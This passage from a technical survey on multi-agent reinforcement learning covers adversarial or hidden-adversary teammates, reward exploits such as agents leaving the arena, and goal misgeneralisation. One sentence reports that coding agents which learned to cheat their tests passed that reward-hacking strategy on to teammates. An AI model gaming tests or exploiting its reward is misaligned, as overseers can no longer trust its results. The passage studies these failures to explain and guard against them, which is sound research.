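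Full communication makes the calculation easier because the teammates can pool everything they see. They then act like a single player that remembers all its observations, so standard methods for two-player games apply. Without messages during play, the team is more like a player that keeps forgetting what it has seen, because each teammate acts without knowing what the others have observed.

Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, used this comparison to convert a game between two teams into an equivalent game between two players that forget nothing. Their method covers teams that coordinate only before play. The size of the new representation grows in proportion to

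$$|\mathcal{H}|\,(b+1)^{k+1},$$

where $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of positions in the original game, $b$ is the largest number of actions available at any point, and $k$ now measures how much teammates' information differs. With two actions, the second factor is 9 when $k$ is 1 and 177,147 when $k$ is 10. In tests on standard games, the method was much faster than earlier ones when $k$ was small. A team whose members see nearly the same things can therefore plan against an adversary fairly cheaply, even if they can't talk during play.

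Celli and Gatti's worst cases may also be unusual. They found that teams in randomly generated games lost very little by being unable to communicate during play. But random games seldom include a lookout whose information decides the outcome, while designers often give a robot team a scout to provide that kind of information.

### Games that continue over many states

*Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2022) studies learning agents in a changing environment. An adversarial team Markov game has states, actions and discounted rewards, as in the networked team, but all teammates receive the same reward and the adversary loses whatever the team gains. Everyone knows who the adversary is, and the teammates cannot communicate.

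In each round of their algorithm, every teammate makes a small change to its own policy that would raise the team's return if nobody else changed. The adversary then switches to its best response to the team's new policies. After enough rounds, a separate calculation finds a policy for the adversary that forms an approximate Nash equilibrium with the team's policies.

The running time is polynomial in the number of states and in the sum of the players' action counts. For ten robots with five actions each, the sum is 50. A planner that treated the team as one player would have to consider $5^{10}$ joint actions, or about 9.8 million. The method also works when the teammates' rewards differ, as long as some single function changes by the same amount as any member's own return whenever that member alone changes its policy.

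This speed is consistent with the hardness results because the algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium that may not be the team's best. In the bit game, suppose both teammates pick 1 with probability 0.99 and the adversary always guesses 1. The team then scores once in 10,000 rounds on average, compared with the one in 4 it can guarantee. If one teammate switched to always picking 0, the team would still score only once in 100 rounds, so these strategies count as an approximate equilibrium at a tolerance of 0.01.

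All these results assume that the team knows whom to keep its plans from. Coordination that helps against an outsider can make a team more vulnerable to a hidden adversary. If the teammates trust the guesser in the bit game, it sees the coin flip too, so it guesses the shared bit every time and the team never scores. Private, independent choices would still guarantee 1/4.

### When any member could be the adversary

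Teams that don't expect an adversary can do very badly. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) cut a StarCraft team's win rate from 98.9 per cent to zero by manipulating what one member observed.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, modelled a team that knows an adversary may be present but not which member it is. At the start of each episode, each agent is randomly assigned a type, cooperative or adversarial, which it keeps for the whole episode. Game theorists call this random assignment a move by nature. An attacker controls the adversarial agent and tries to minimise the cooperative agents' shared reward. The cooperative agents can't see one another's types, but they can update their beliefs about them by observing behaviour.

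Li and colleagues contrast two ways of planning. Let $\tau$ be the list of all the members' types, $p(\tau)$ its probability before the episode starts, and $H$ what an agent has seen and done so far. For a given $\tau$, $V_\tau(s)$ is the team's expected return from state $s$. As before, $\pi^+$ is the cooperative agents' joint policy and $\pi^-$ the adversary's. The ex ante approach uses the prior throughout, while the ex interim approach uses the current belief:

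$$\text{ex ante:}\quad \max_{\pi^+}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\tau)}\left[\min_{\pi^-} V_\tau(s)\right]$$

$$\text{ex interim:}\quad \max_{\pi^+}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\tau \mid H)}\left[\min_{\pi^-} V_\tau(s)\right]$$

For example, suppose an assembly robot can wait for a part from its partner or do a small job alone. Waiting earns 10 if the part arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and the small job always earns 6. Either way, the robot sees whether the part arrives. A cooperative partner delivers 90 per cent of the time and an adversary 20 per cent, and the robot initially considers both types equally likely. Waiting therefore earns an average of 9 with a cooperative partner and 2 with an adversary, or 5.5 overall. This is less than the 6 from the small job, so the robot begins by working alone.

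If it plans ex ante, it works alone at every step and always earns 6. If it plans ex interim, one delivery is enough to change its choice. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the partner is an adversary falls to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 0.18,$$

and waiting is now worth about 7.7. With a cooperative partner, the robot's average earnings approach 9 per step. If the first part fails to arrive, the probability rises to 0.89 and the robot goes on working alone.

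The label "ex ante" is slightly misleading here. In ordinary decision theory, an agent can plan in advance how to respond to everything it might see, and the best such plan already allows for learning. Li and colleagues' ex ante agents do worse because they never update their original probabilities for the types, not because they plan early.

### What the theory guarantees

Li and colleagues proved that, as time goes to infinity, the ex interim policy does at least as well as the ex ante policy against the worst-case adversary. They assume a finite number of possible type lists, each with a positive prior probability. They also assume that agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and always choose what is best under those beliefs.

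The proof has two steps. First, with enough evidence, the agents' beliefs converge to the true types. Second, a policy that is best for the true types earns at least as much as any other policy, including the ex ante one.

The first step requires a positive prior and a difference between how an adversary and a cooperative partner would behave. If an adversary delivers parts exactly as often as a cooperative partner would, the robot's belief stays at 0.5 however long it watches. The proof relies on a general result about Bayes' rule and doesn't cover an adversary that imitates an ally.

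The result also does not cover how long the agents take to learn the types, and they may suffer most of the damage before they have learned them. In Li and colleagues' StarCraft experiments, for instance, the discount factor was 0.95. A reward 100 steps away therefore counted for about 0.6 per cent of an immediate one, and an advantage that appeared that late would hardly affect the return.

Li and colleagues also showed that an equilibrium of each kind exists, but the agents may need to randomise to reach it, as they do in the bit game.

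### Three experiments with unknown types

Once the team is in use, an agent can't apply Bayes' rule exactly because it doesn't know its teammates' policies. Li and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to estimate each member's type from the agent's past observations. They knew the true types during training, so they could correct the network's estimates. Half of the training episodes had no adversary, and the other half had one, chosen at random from the team. The adversary learned alongside the cooperative agents, with more frequent updates.

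They tested the method in three games:

- In a matrix game, two agents play 100 rounds. In one state they earn rewards for choosing the same action, and in the other for choosing different actions.
- In Level-Based Foraging, four agents on a 12-by-12 grid collect food that they can pick up only by working together.
- In a StarCraft battle, four marines fight three opponents under the game's own control. When one of the four is an adversary, three have to win without its help.

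After training, Li and colleagues froze the team's policies and trained a new adversary against them, attacking each member in turn and repeating the process with five random seeds. The table shows the highest reward a team can achieve under attack and how far the method's average reward exceeded the baselines' across disturbances that included trained adversaries, members that acted at random, false observations, and adversaries trained against a different team.

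| Game | Highest reward under attack | Average gain over baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix game | 50 | 5.81% |
| Level-Based Foraging | 1.0 | 5.88% |
| StarCraft | 20 | 25.45% |

Against the newly trained adversaries, the method came close to the highest achievable reward in all three games. It also did as well as a version whose agents were told everyone's true type. The agents therefore seem to have recognised adversaries quickly enough that being told the types would have helped little.

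In the matrix game, the ceiling is 50 because an agent that chooses at random matches any opponent in half of the 100 rounds, and a worst-case adversary can prevent it from matching more often.

The teams fought differently in the StarCraft games. One adversary moved away from the fight and drew two ordinary teammates after it, leaving the last marine to face three opponents. Agents that planned ex ante sometimes retreated at the right moment, but they split their fire between two opponents. In one battle, the adversary moved forward and two damaged marines retreated as though it were coming to help, exposing a third that was nearly destroyed. The agents that updated their beliefs concentrated their fire, and healthy marines moved forward to shield damaged ones.

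The comparison may overstate the value of beliefs about types. According to the published settings, the networks that chose actions had no memory in any of these methods, but the new method also had a belief network that summarised past observations, and the ex ante version did not. Some of the improvement could therefore have come simply from having a memory. A fairer test would give the ex ante agents a memory of the same size without training it to predict types.

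The games also restricted what the adversary could do. Li and colleagues turned off collisions in the foraging game, so an adversary couldn't block a teammate's path, and StarCraft's rules prevented it from shooting its allies. Recognising an adversary may help less in settings where the adversary can physically obstruct its teammates.

### The cost of guarding against an absent adversary

Precautions lower the reward when everyone is honest. Beside a cooperative partner, the assembly robot earns an average of 9 per step by waiting and 3 less by working alone. Beside an adversary, working alone earns it 4 more than waiting. If the robot can't learn from experience, working alone is better only when the probability of an adversary is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

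The robot can lose much less by updating its suspicion as it watches its partner. Suppose that only one partner in 1,000 is an adversary, but the robot starts by assuming a 50 per cent chance. Each delivery divides the odds that its partner is an adversary by 4.5, so about five deliveries bring the robot's estimate down to one in 1,000. The robot changes its behaviour after the first delivery, so with a cooperative partner it usually loses only a few points through suspicion. The loss stays large if allies and adversaries behave alike for a long time, or if the robot can learn about its partner only by relying on it.

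Li and colleagues report that their teams did as well without an adversary as teams trained by a standard cooperative method. This shows that teams in these games can gain some protection without losing cooperative reward, but the training procedure made such a result likely. It saved a new version of the team only if that version was more robust and earned no less in the cooperative setting. It would therefore have discarded a version that gave up a little cooperative reward for much more protection, and the experiments don't show how much reward a team would have to give up for greater protection.

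Li and colleagues' difficulties with other methods suggest that preparing for an adversary can make cooperation much harder to learn. One baseline trains each agent as though all the others might act against it, which gives the agent little reason to learn tasks that depend on them. When the researchers set its assumed disturbances high, the agents could not learn the cooperative task at all, so the researchers had to use the largest setting that still allowed full cooperation. Another baseline, designed for false observations, failed to learn the matrix game until they reduced its disturbances to a tenth of the recommended size.

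### An adversary that earns trust first

The assembly robot is well protected against an adversary that never delivers. It works alone from the start and earns 6 per step, or 108 over 18 steps.

A more patient adversary delivers the first ten parts and then stops. The robot works alone at the first step and earns 6, then waits for the part at each of the next nine steps and earns 10 each time. By then it puts the probability of an adversary at about three in ten million. Each missing part multiplies those odds by 8, so the robot waits through eight failures before it gives up. It earns 6 + 90 + 0 = 96 over the same 18 steps, so the adversary does more damage by helping first than it could by sabotaging from the start.

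Higher stakes favour the patient adversary even more. If one missing part also ruined a machine worth 100, the first failure would wipe out everything the robot had gained by trusting its partner.

The robot could limit this loss by never letting its estimate fall below, say, 5 per cent. It would then stop waiting after two failures and earn 132 over the 18 steps. But even a good partner sometimes fails twice in a row, and the robot would then stop relying on it for a while without good reason.

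The problem is harder if the robot knows that an adversary may be patient, delivering as reliably as an ally until it strikes. Early deliveries are then no evidence of good intentions, and the robot's belief that its partner is an adversary stays at 50 per cent. It has to work alone even beside honest partners, losing 3 per step. Guarding against patient adversaries therefore increases the loss from suspicion, unless the robot has other evidence or can test its partner on tasks where betrayal would do little harm.

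Li and colleagues' experiments don't settle how serious the problem is. The adversary in their model can base its actions on what has happened so far, so it could behave well at first, but they don't report that any adversary learned to do so. They mention adversaries that interfere only some of the time as a straightforward extension, but don't test them. Their games also give an adversary little reason to wait, because it tries to lower the team's total reward and every step of real help raises it. Waiting suits an adversary with one valuable opportunity, such as a delivery robot that behaves perfectly until it carries something worth stealing.

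### Unfamiliar partners

Li and colleagues' agents trained with the teammates they later worked with. In ad hoc teamwork, by contrast, an agent must cooperate with partners it has never met, as when power plants with different owners connect their control systems. Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly argued in *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries* (2022) that researchers in this field had mostly assumed every newcomer would cooperate.

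Robots trained to cooperate can fail at their task when an adversary replaces a teammate. In the search-and-rescue simulation in *AdverSAR* (Rahman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2022), two robots trained as a cooperative pair found all the targets on a 20-by-20 grid in 1,625 steps on average. The researchers also trained a team of three, then replaced one robot with an adversary that earned rewards when its teammates revisited cells they had already searched. The two remaining robots did not find the targets within the limit of 18,000 steps.

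The adversary's actions may not fully explain why part of the grid went unsearched. The pair had learned to search as two, but the other robots had learned to divide the grid among three and might also have left part of it unsearched if the third robot had broken down. A test with a motionless third robot would separate the effect of the adversary's actions from the effect of losing a searcher.

Fujimoto and colleagues point out that an agent may need to treat an adversary differently from a low-skill partner. They suggest that a formal model should specify how often adversaries join the team and how much they vary, and that its rewards should account for their number and types. Li and colleagues' model covers part of this with a prior over types, but every member in it is either fully cooperative or as harmful as possible.

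Suppose the assembly robot meets an honest but clumsy partner that delivers half the time. The robot's model includes only two types of partner, a reliable one that delivers 90 per cent of the time and an adversary that delivers 20 per cent. A long record of 50 per cent fits the adversary better, so the robot works alone and earns 6 per step. If it could ask for each part twice without a penalty, the clumsy partner would deliver at least once 75 per cent of the time, and waiting would earn 7.5. Asking twice wouldn't help with an adversary, which could refuse both times. The robot loses 1.5 per step by treating the clumsy partner as an adversary, because its model has no type for clumsy partners.

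## How does a team depart from its stated goal when no member is adversarial?

A team can depart from its stated goal even when every member is cooperative, truthful and in working order. Unequal communication weights can make an honest team maximise an unequally weighted average of its members' returns. Four other causes do not depend on these weights. The reward may not express what the designers wanted, or a shared reward may not show which members earned it. Agents that learn at the same time may settle on a safe joint action and never find the best one. A policy may also earn high rewards in training by following a cue that coincides with the goal, such as a place or a colour, and keep following it after conditions change.

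Engineers need to know which cause is at work, because a remedy for one can make another worse.

### When the reward does not express the goal

Suppose a town wants three delivery robots to help every district, and trains them to maximise their average reward. Under one plan, one district gets all the deliveries and the robots receive rewards of 9, 0 and 0. Under another, they receive 3 each. The average is 3 either way, so training doesn't favour the second plan, and it would favour the first if the reward from the favoured district rose by 0.1. The robots would be maximising their training signal correctly, but that signal doesn't measure whether every district got help.

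Garrido-Merchán distinguishes utilitarian welfare, the sum of the members' returns, from egalitarian welfare, the return of the worst-off member. The two plans tie on the first measure and score 0 and 3 on the second. The measures can conflict only when members' rewards differ, because if all members receive the same reward, both favour the same plan. According to *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), cooperative methods usually maximise either the members' total reward or a single common reward. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) gives an example of the problem with maximising the total. A strict calculation might require a healthy person to give a kidney to a stranger, because the stranger gains more than the donor loses.

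One remedy is to give extra weight to members who have little. If $x_i$ is member $i$'s return, an α-fair objective maximises

$$\sum_i \frac{x_i^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha},$$

with logarithms in place of the fractions when $\alpha = 1$. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the ordinary sum, and as $\alpha$ grows the objective approaches the egalitarian one. With $\alpha = 1/2$, the team in effect adds up square roots. The plan (9, 0, 0) then scores 3 and the plan (3, 3, 3) scores about 5.2, so the robots serve every district. But (1, 1, 1) also scores 3, which means the team would be as content with three deliveries spread evenly as with nine in one place. No calculation can tell the designers whether that is the right exchange.

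*α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) builds a training method for teams around this family of objectives. It criticises earlier methods that impose fairness as a constraint, because they often work only in the environments they were designed for. Designers must also choose the period over which to compare members. If the robots take turns, so that each district gets 9 every third day, a penalty calculated daily would punish an arrangement that treats everyone equally over the cycle. Designers must also decide whom to compare. *Learning Fair Policies* measures fairness between users instead of agents, which suits the town better because one robot can serve several districts.

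Rewards can also fail because agents find an unforeseen way to collect them. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulation. After a preparation phase, each hider earned 1 at every step when all the hiders were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the reverse. The hiders learned to barricade themselves behind boxes, the seekers learned to climb in over ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps out of reach. After 380 million episodes, the seekers learned to stand on a loose box, grab it and ride it to the shelter, because the simulation let agents push themselves along without touching the ground. Some hiders shielded themselves with boxes and ran out of the environment.

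A hider that has left the arena is out of sight, so it earns the full reward, but it is no longer playing the game the designers intended. Box surfing is harder to classify. The seekers found the hiders, as their objective required, but they used a flaw in the simulated physics that wouldn't help a real robot.

The usual remedy is to correct the reward or the simulation. Baker and colleagues penalised agents 10 points for going too far outside an 18-metre square. A hider gains 2 points per step by being hidden instead of visible, so it would recover a single penalty after five steps but would always lose more than it gained if the penalty applied at every step. Such corrections only deal with exploits that somebody has noticed, and scores may not reveal them, because the rewards of two competing teams can stay level when both improve. Baker and colleagues therefore tracked how far the agents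 moved boxes and ramps, and they left methods for preventing exploits to future work.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents that had learned in training to cheat their tests could pass the strategy on to teammates.

### When a shared reward hides who contributed

Even a reward that expresses the goal perfectly may teach a member very little. Suppose ten members share the sum of their contributions. Each contribution varies by chance with a variance of 1, and one member has an action that adds 0.2 on average. After $n$ trials, the standard error of that member's average reward is $\sqrt{10/n}$. The action begins to stand out when the error falls to 0.2:

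$$n = \frac{10}{0.2^2} = 250.$$

If the member saw only its own contribution, 25 trials would be enough. To reduce the error to half the effect, it would need 1,000 trials with the shared reward, or 100 with only its own contribution. Dividing the sum by ten to get the team average doesn't help, because that shrinks the effect and the noise equally.

Credit assignment, the problem of working out which decisions led to a reward, becomes harder as teams take more steps before they receive one. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes a system of language-model agents that takes up to 1,500 coordinated steps, and argues that a single reward at the end gives each decision a weak and fragile signal.

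A team member may become a "lazy agent" that stops contributing. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues named this problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) and traced it to agents' limited view of one another. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains how it can arise. Once one agent has learned something useful, a second agent's exploration may disrupt it and lower the shared reward, which discourages the second agent from exploring.

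Suppose one robot has learned to deliver eight parcels an hour through a narrow corridor. An untrained teammate tries to help, but it delivers nothing and gets in the way, so the total falls to six. The total is eight when the teammate stays parked, so it learns to do that, although with practice the two could deliver 14. Both robots have the right objective and an accurate reward. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) reports lazy agents among language models that reason together, and attributes them to how the training method calculates its loss.

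Free-riding looks much the same from outside, but a free-rider is self-interested, whereas the parked robot is cooperative but badly taught. Working lowers a free-rider's own reward and not its teammates', so it does better if they do the work. Suppose two robots each gain 10 if either of them clears the aisle, and the one that clears it loses 2. A robot that is sure its partner will clear the aisle earns 10 by resting and 8 by working. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) found that a standard method of training each agent independently consistently produced free-riding on its collaborative tasks. The paper's remedy is to make agents cautious about what their partners might do. If the robot allows for a 30 per cent chance that its partner fails to clear the aisle, it expects only 7 from resting, so it does the work.

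Caution wouldn't help the parked robot, which needs a clearer reward. A difference reward supplies one by comparing the team's result with what the result would have been without agent $i$:

$$D_i(z) = G(z) - G(z_{-i})$$

Here $z$ is what all the agents did, $G$ is the team's reward, and $z_{-i}$ leaves out agent $i$'s contribution. In the team of ten, the other nine members' contributions appear in both terms and cancel, so the member again needs 25 trials instead of 250. According to *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the design aims to let an agent gain only when the team gains, and to have the other agents affect its signal as little as possible.

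The subtraction leaves the team's objective alone. If the agents choose their actions independently, the second term contributes nothing to agent $i$'s expected policy update:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\theta^i} \log \pi^i(a^i)\, G(z_{-i})\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[G(z_{-i})\right]\, \nabla_{\theta^i} \sum_{a^i} \pi^i(a^i) = 0,$$

because the probabilities of agent $i$'s actions always add up to 1. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, proved a corresponding result for systems of language models. Contribution signals keep the system's gradient, so they can help only by reducing noise. In a training run with nine agents, such a signal led to faster learning than the shared reward and tolerated twice the learning rate. They also proved that rewarding only the agent whose output the system selects is biased, because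 each agent then learns to win selection at its competitors' expense.

$G(z_{-i})$ is hard to find because the team never observes what would have happened without agent $i$. *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019) notes that designers can estimate it when they can't calculate it. The quality of the estimate then matters. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) added several kinds of noise to the reward values used in the calculation. The method coped well with ordinary random errors but gave wrong signals when some reward values were missing.

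Credit is also harder to assign when members can replace one another. Suppose a job worth 10 needs robot 3, which has the only gripper, and one carrier, which can be robot 1 or robot 2. When all three take part, robot 3's difference reward is 10 and each carrier's is 0, because the other carrier could have done the carrying alone. The Shapley value, a method of dividing credit from game theory, averages what a member adds over every order in which the team could assemble. Robot 3 adds 10 unless it comes first, so it gets 6.67, and each carrier gets 1.67. Garrido-Merchán uses the figures 10 and 6.67 to show that the difference reward counts only what a member adds when it joins last.

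The Shapley division can encourage wasted work, although it looks fairer. If the team's reward falls by 1 for each robot that carries, robot 1's difference reward is −1, so it correctly learns to rest while robot 2 carries. If robot 1 is instead rewarded with its Shapley value, which is 0.67, it keeps carrying.

To remedy lazy agents, Sunehag and colleagues had the team learn a separate value function for each member, assuming that these values add up to the team's. This improved results on a range of tasks in which agents saw only part of the environment. But the assumption fails when members are redundant. Suppose either of two pumps can keep a plant running, and each of two agents can repair its own pump or do nothing. The team's reward is −10 if neither repairs, and otherwise −1 for each repair. If the agents try all four combinations equally often, the team's reward averages −1.5 when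 a given agent repairs and −5.5 when it does nothing. Separate values therefore lead both to repair, for a reward of −2, when one repair would have given −1. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) analyses a repair game of this kind and finds that redundancy exposes the limits of such methods.

A shared reward doesn't always do noticeable harm. In *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021), independent learners played Space Invaders about as well with a team reward as with individual ones. Noise from one teammate only doubles the variance of the learning signal, so a small team is a mild test of the problem. A large team that rarely receives a reward is more vulnerable to this noise.

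### When agents settle for a safe joint action

Two agents can miss the best outcome even if they receive the same noiseless reward. Claus and Boutilier (1998) showed this in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* with a small example called the climbing game. Agents A and B each choose action 0, 1 or 2, and both receive the reward in the table.

| | A plays 0 | A plays 1 | A plays 2 | B's average |
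|---|---|---|---|---|
| B plays 0 | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| B plays 1 | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 |
| B plays 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |
| A's average | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 | |

The best result is 11, when both agents play action 0. Early in training, each agent faces a partner that chooses roughly at random. Action 0 then earns each agent −6.33 on average, because the −30 outweighs the 11. Action 2 has the highest average for both, so they begin by playing it together and earn 5.

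While A keeps playing 2, B discovers that action 1 earns 6 and switches. With B playing 1, A finds that it can earn 7 by also playing 1. Neither can then do better by changing alone, and in Claus and Boutilier's simulation the agents remained at 7.

A and B would have to change actions together to leave this outcome. If B plays 1 with probability 0.95 and each of the other actions with probability 0.025, A earns about −28 on average when it tries action 0. If B played only actions 0 and 1, action 0 would be A's best choice only if B played it more than about 77 per cent of the time. Below that threshold, A would do better with the safe action 2 than with action 0. For B, the threshold is about 73 per cent.

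Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation: each agent judges an action by how well it works with many partner actions, instead of with the right one. The problem can arise only when each agent has at least three actions. Wei and Luke (2016) suggest in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* that this is why it seldom appeared in the small test problems common in the field.

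More information doesn't necessarily help. Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that saw each other's actions and learned the value of every combination of those actions. These agents can learn that a payoff of 11 is available, but they still choose according to what they expect their partner to do. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a similar result for a critic that sees everyone's actions during training. In the climbing game, this critic gives each agent the same expected policy update as a separate critic would, because the update still averages over the partner's current behaviour.

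A more effective approach is to make the agents optimistic, so that each judges an action by the best result it has ever produced. Action 0 then scores 11, and both agents choose it. Claus and Boutilier tried this on a different game, with two joint actions worth 10, a safe one worth 2, and a loss of 10 if the agents aimed at different good outcomes. Purely optimistic agents did badly because they couldn't coordinate on one of the 10s. Agents that also considered what their partner was likely to do reached a good outcome every time.

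Optimistic learners can choose badly when rewards vary by chance. If one action yields 20 once in a hundred tries and nothing otherwise, an agent that remembers only the best result will prefer it to an action that always yields 11, even though the first action averages only 0.2. Wei and Luke's lenient learners therefore judge actions by their best results at first, while their partners are still making poor choices, and gradually shift to averages. The lenient method was in the top group more often than any of the other methods for independent learners it was compared with.

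*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most optimistic methods are rules of thumb, and derives a version from the mathematical theory of risk. Its results point to a conflict between remedies. Caution about partners discourages free-riding, but in the climbing game it makes an agent give more weight to the −30 payoff and even less likely to try action 0. An engineer who makes the whole team more cautious because one robot is idle may therefore lock the team into an inferior routine elsewhere.

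Unlucky sampling can add to the problem. If two agents each choose among three actions at random, the probability that nine tries never include a particular joint action is $(8/9)^9$, or about 35 per cent. In *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies*, Corrado and Hanna (2025) used a central controller to steer agents towards joint actions they had tried less often than their policies implied. This made independent learners more likely to reach the best joint policy. However, the method needs a controller during training and can only correct for unlucky samples. In the climbing game, the averages favour action 2 even with perfectly representative data.

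### When a policy learns the wrong feature

The agents in the climbing game fall short of the best possible reward during training, when an engineer can measure the gap. A policy can also pass every test in training and go wrong later. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

In one experiment, a single agent played CoinRun, a video game in which it crosses a level from left to right, avoids enemies and earns a reward of 10 for touching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. The researchers then moved it to random places. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in training, so nothing in the agent's experience favoured getting the coin.

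Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. It differs from a badly specified reward, under which an agent can score well while doing something the designers did not intend, as a hider does when it leaves the arena. In CoinRun, the reward described the goal correctly and the agent scored poorly on it.

The feature doesn't have to match the goal perfectly. In another game, the agent collected keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening them. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to gather keys it couldn't use, and only then opened the last chests.

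The CoinRun agent's critic gave the highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers made that wall passable, the agent walked through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, moving away from the place its critic valued most. The actor and critic had learned different substitutes for the coin. In the consensus method, members average their critics but keep separate policies, so they might pursue different things in new conditions even if the critic they agree on is correct. Nobody seems to have tested this.

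The standard remedy is more varied training. Goal generalisation improved greatly when only 2 per cent of CoinRun levels had a randomly placed coin. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere in a level. But designers have to know which features to vary, and in CoinRun they knew because they had built the misleading feature themselves.

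*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a way to give rare but informative levels more weight in training. Suppose one CoinRun level in 1,000 has a displaced coin. Ignoring it lowers an agent's average reward of 10 by at most 0.01, which gives the agent little reason to change. The paper instead considers training that minimises worst-case regret. Regret is the gap between what the agent earned on a level and what it could have earned, so ignoring a displaced coin produces a regret of 10 on that level. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises worst-case expected regret. In its experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, though they didn't always find the policy that minimises worst-case regret. They also can't select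 a revealing level if the designers' level generator can't produce it.

Later evidence suggests that agents' substitute goals are fairly consistent. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, some on one target and others on two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, for 276 pairs of objects. The agents had never had to choose between objects in training, yet a single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Agents trained on a second target were still partly drawn to features of the first, so retraining an agent for a new task may leave part of its old goal in place.

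These experiments all used single agents in simple games. No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation in a trained team, although agents in a team encounter features that a lone agent does not, including their teammates. Suppose two robots earn a reward when both reach the loading dock, and in training robot 1 always goes straight there. Robot 2 can earn full reward by learning to stay beside robot 1. If robot 1 later develops a fault and returns to its charger, robot 2 will follow it, still steering round every obstacle. By analogy with CoinRun, the designers could try sending robot 1 elsewhere in a few training episodes, but they would need to anticipate the problem first.

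### Telling incompetence from another goal

A robot that heads efficiently for the wrong place may get the same low reward as one that gets stuck, but it is potentially more dangerous. Langosco and colleagues point out that incompetence leads only to accidents, whereas an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states.

Their definition separates the two by asking which explanation makes the behaviour more probable. Let $\tau$ be the path that an agent takes. One calculation, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, averages the probability of that path over agents that pursue various goals. The other, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, averages it over policies that aren't optimised for anything. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low in new conditions and, on average,

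$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

The researchers tried this on a small grid. A policy that kept walking to the goal's old position was millions of times more probable under the first explanation than under the second, so the method classed it as goal-directed. A policy that got stuck when its starting point moved had only about a 7 per cent probability of being goal-directed. The calculation was feasible because the possible goals were the cells of the grid. Langosco and colleagues say it quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

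Many team failures are failures of competence. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) describes how agents tend to overfit to their training partners and develop an "arbitrary handshake". For example, two robots may learn to pass each other on the left. When one of them meets a newcomer that passes on the right, they collide, which serves no goal that either could be pursuing. The natural remedy is training with more varied partners. But the robot that follows its teammate to the charger could train with varied partners and still keep following, unless some of them went somewhere else.

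A team can also appear to have a goal that none of its members has. Agents that have settled on the joint action worth 7 repeat it reliably and return to it whenever they try another, as if 7 were their goal. Yet both are trying to maximise their reward, and a different joint action would give them 11. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that multi-agent systems don't fit naturally into their division between goal-directed agents and unoptimised policies.

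## Can the objective a team is pursuing be read from its behaviour?

Langosco and colleagues could test whether an agent was pursuing a goal because their small grid had only a few possible goals. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts the same task more generally. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting from behaviour and looking for rewards under which that behaviour would be good. There are usually many such rewards, and each is a candidate for the revealed objective. If a team acts on wrong estimates, the reward that best fits its behaviour may represent a goal that most of its members don't have.

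### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. When the reward depends only on the state, Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition that such a reward must satisfy:

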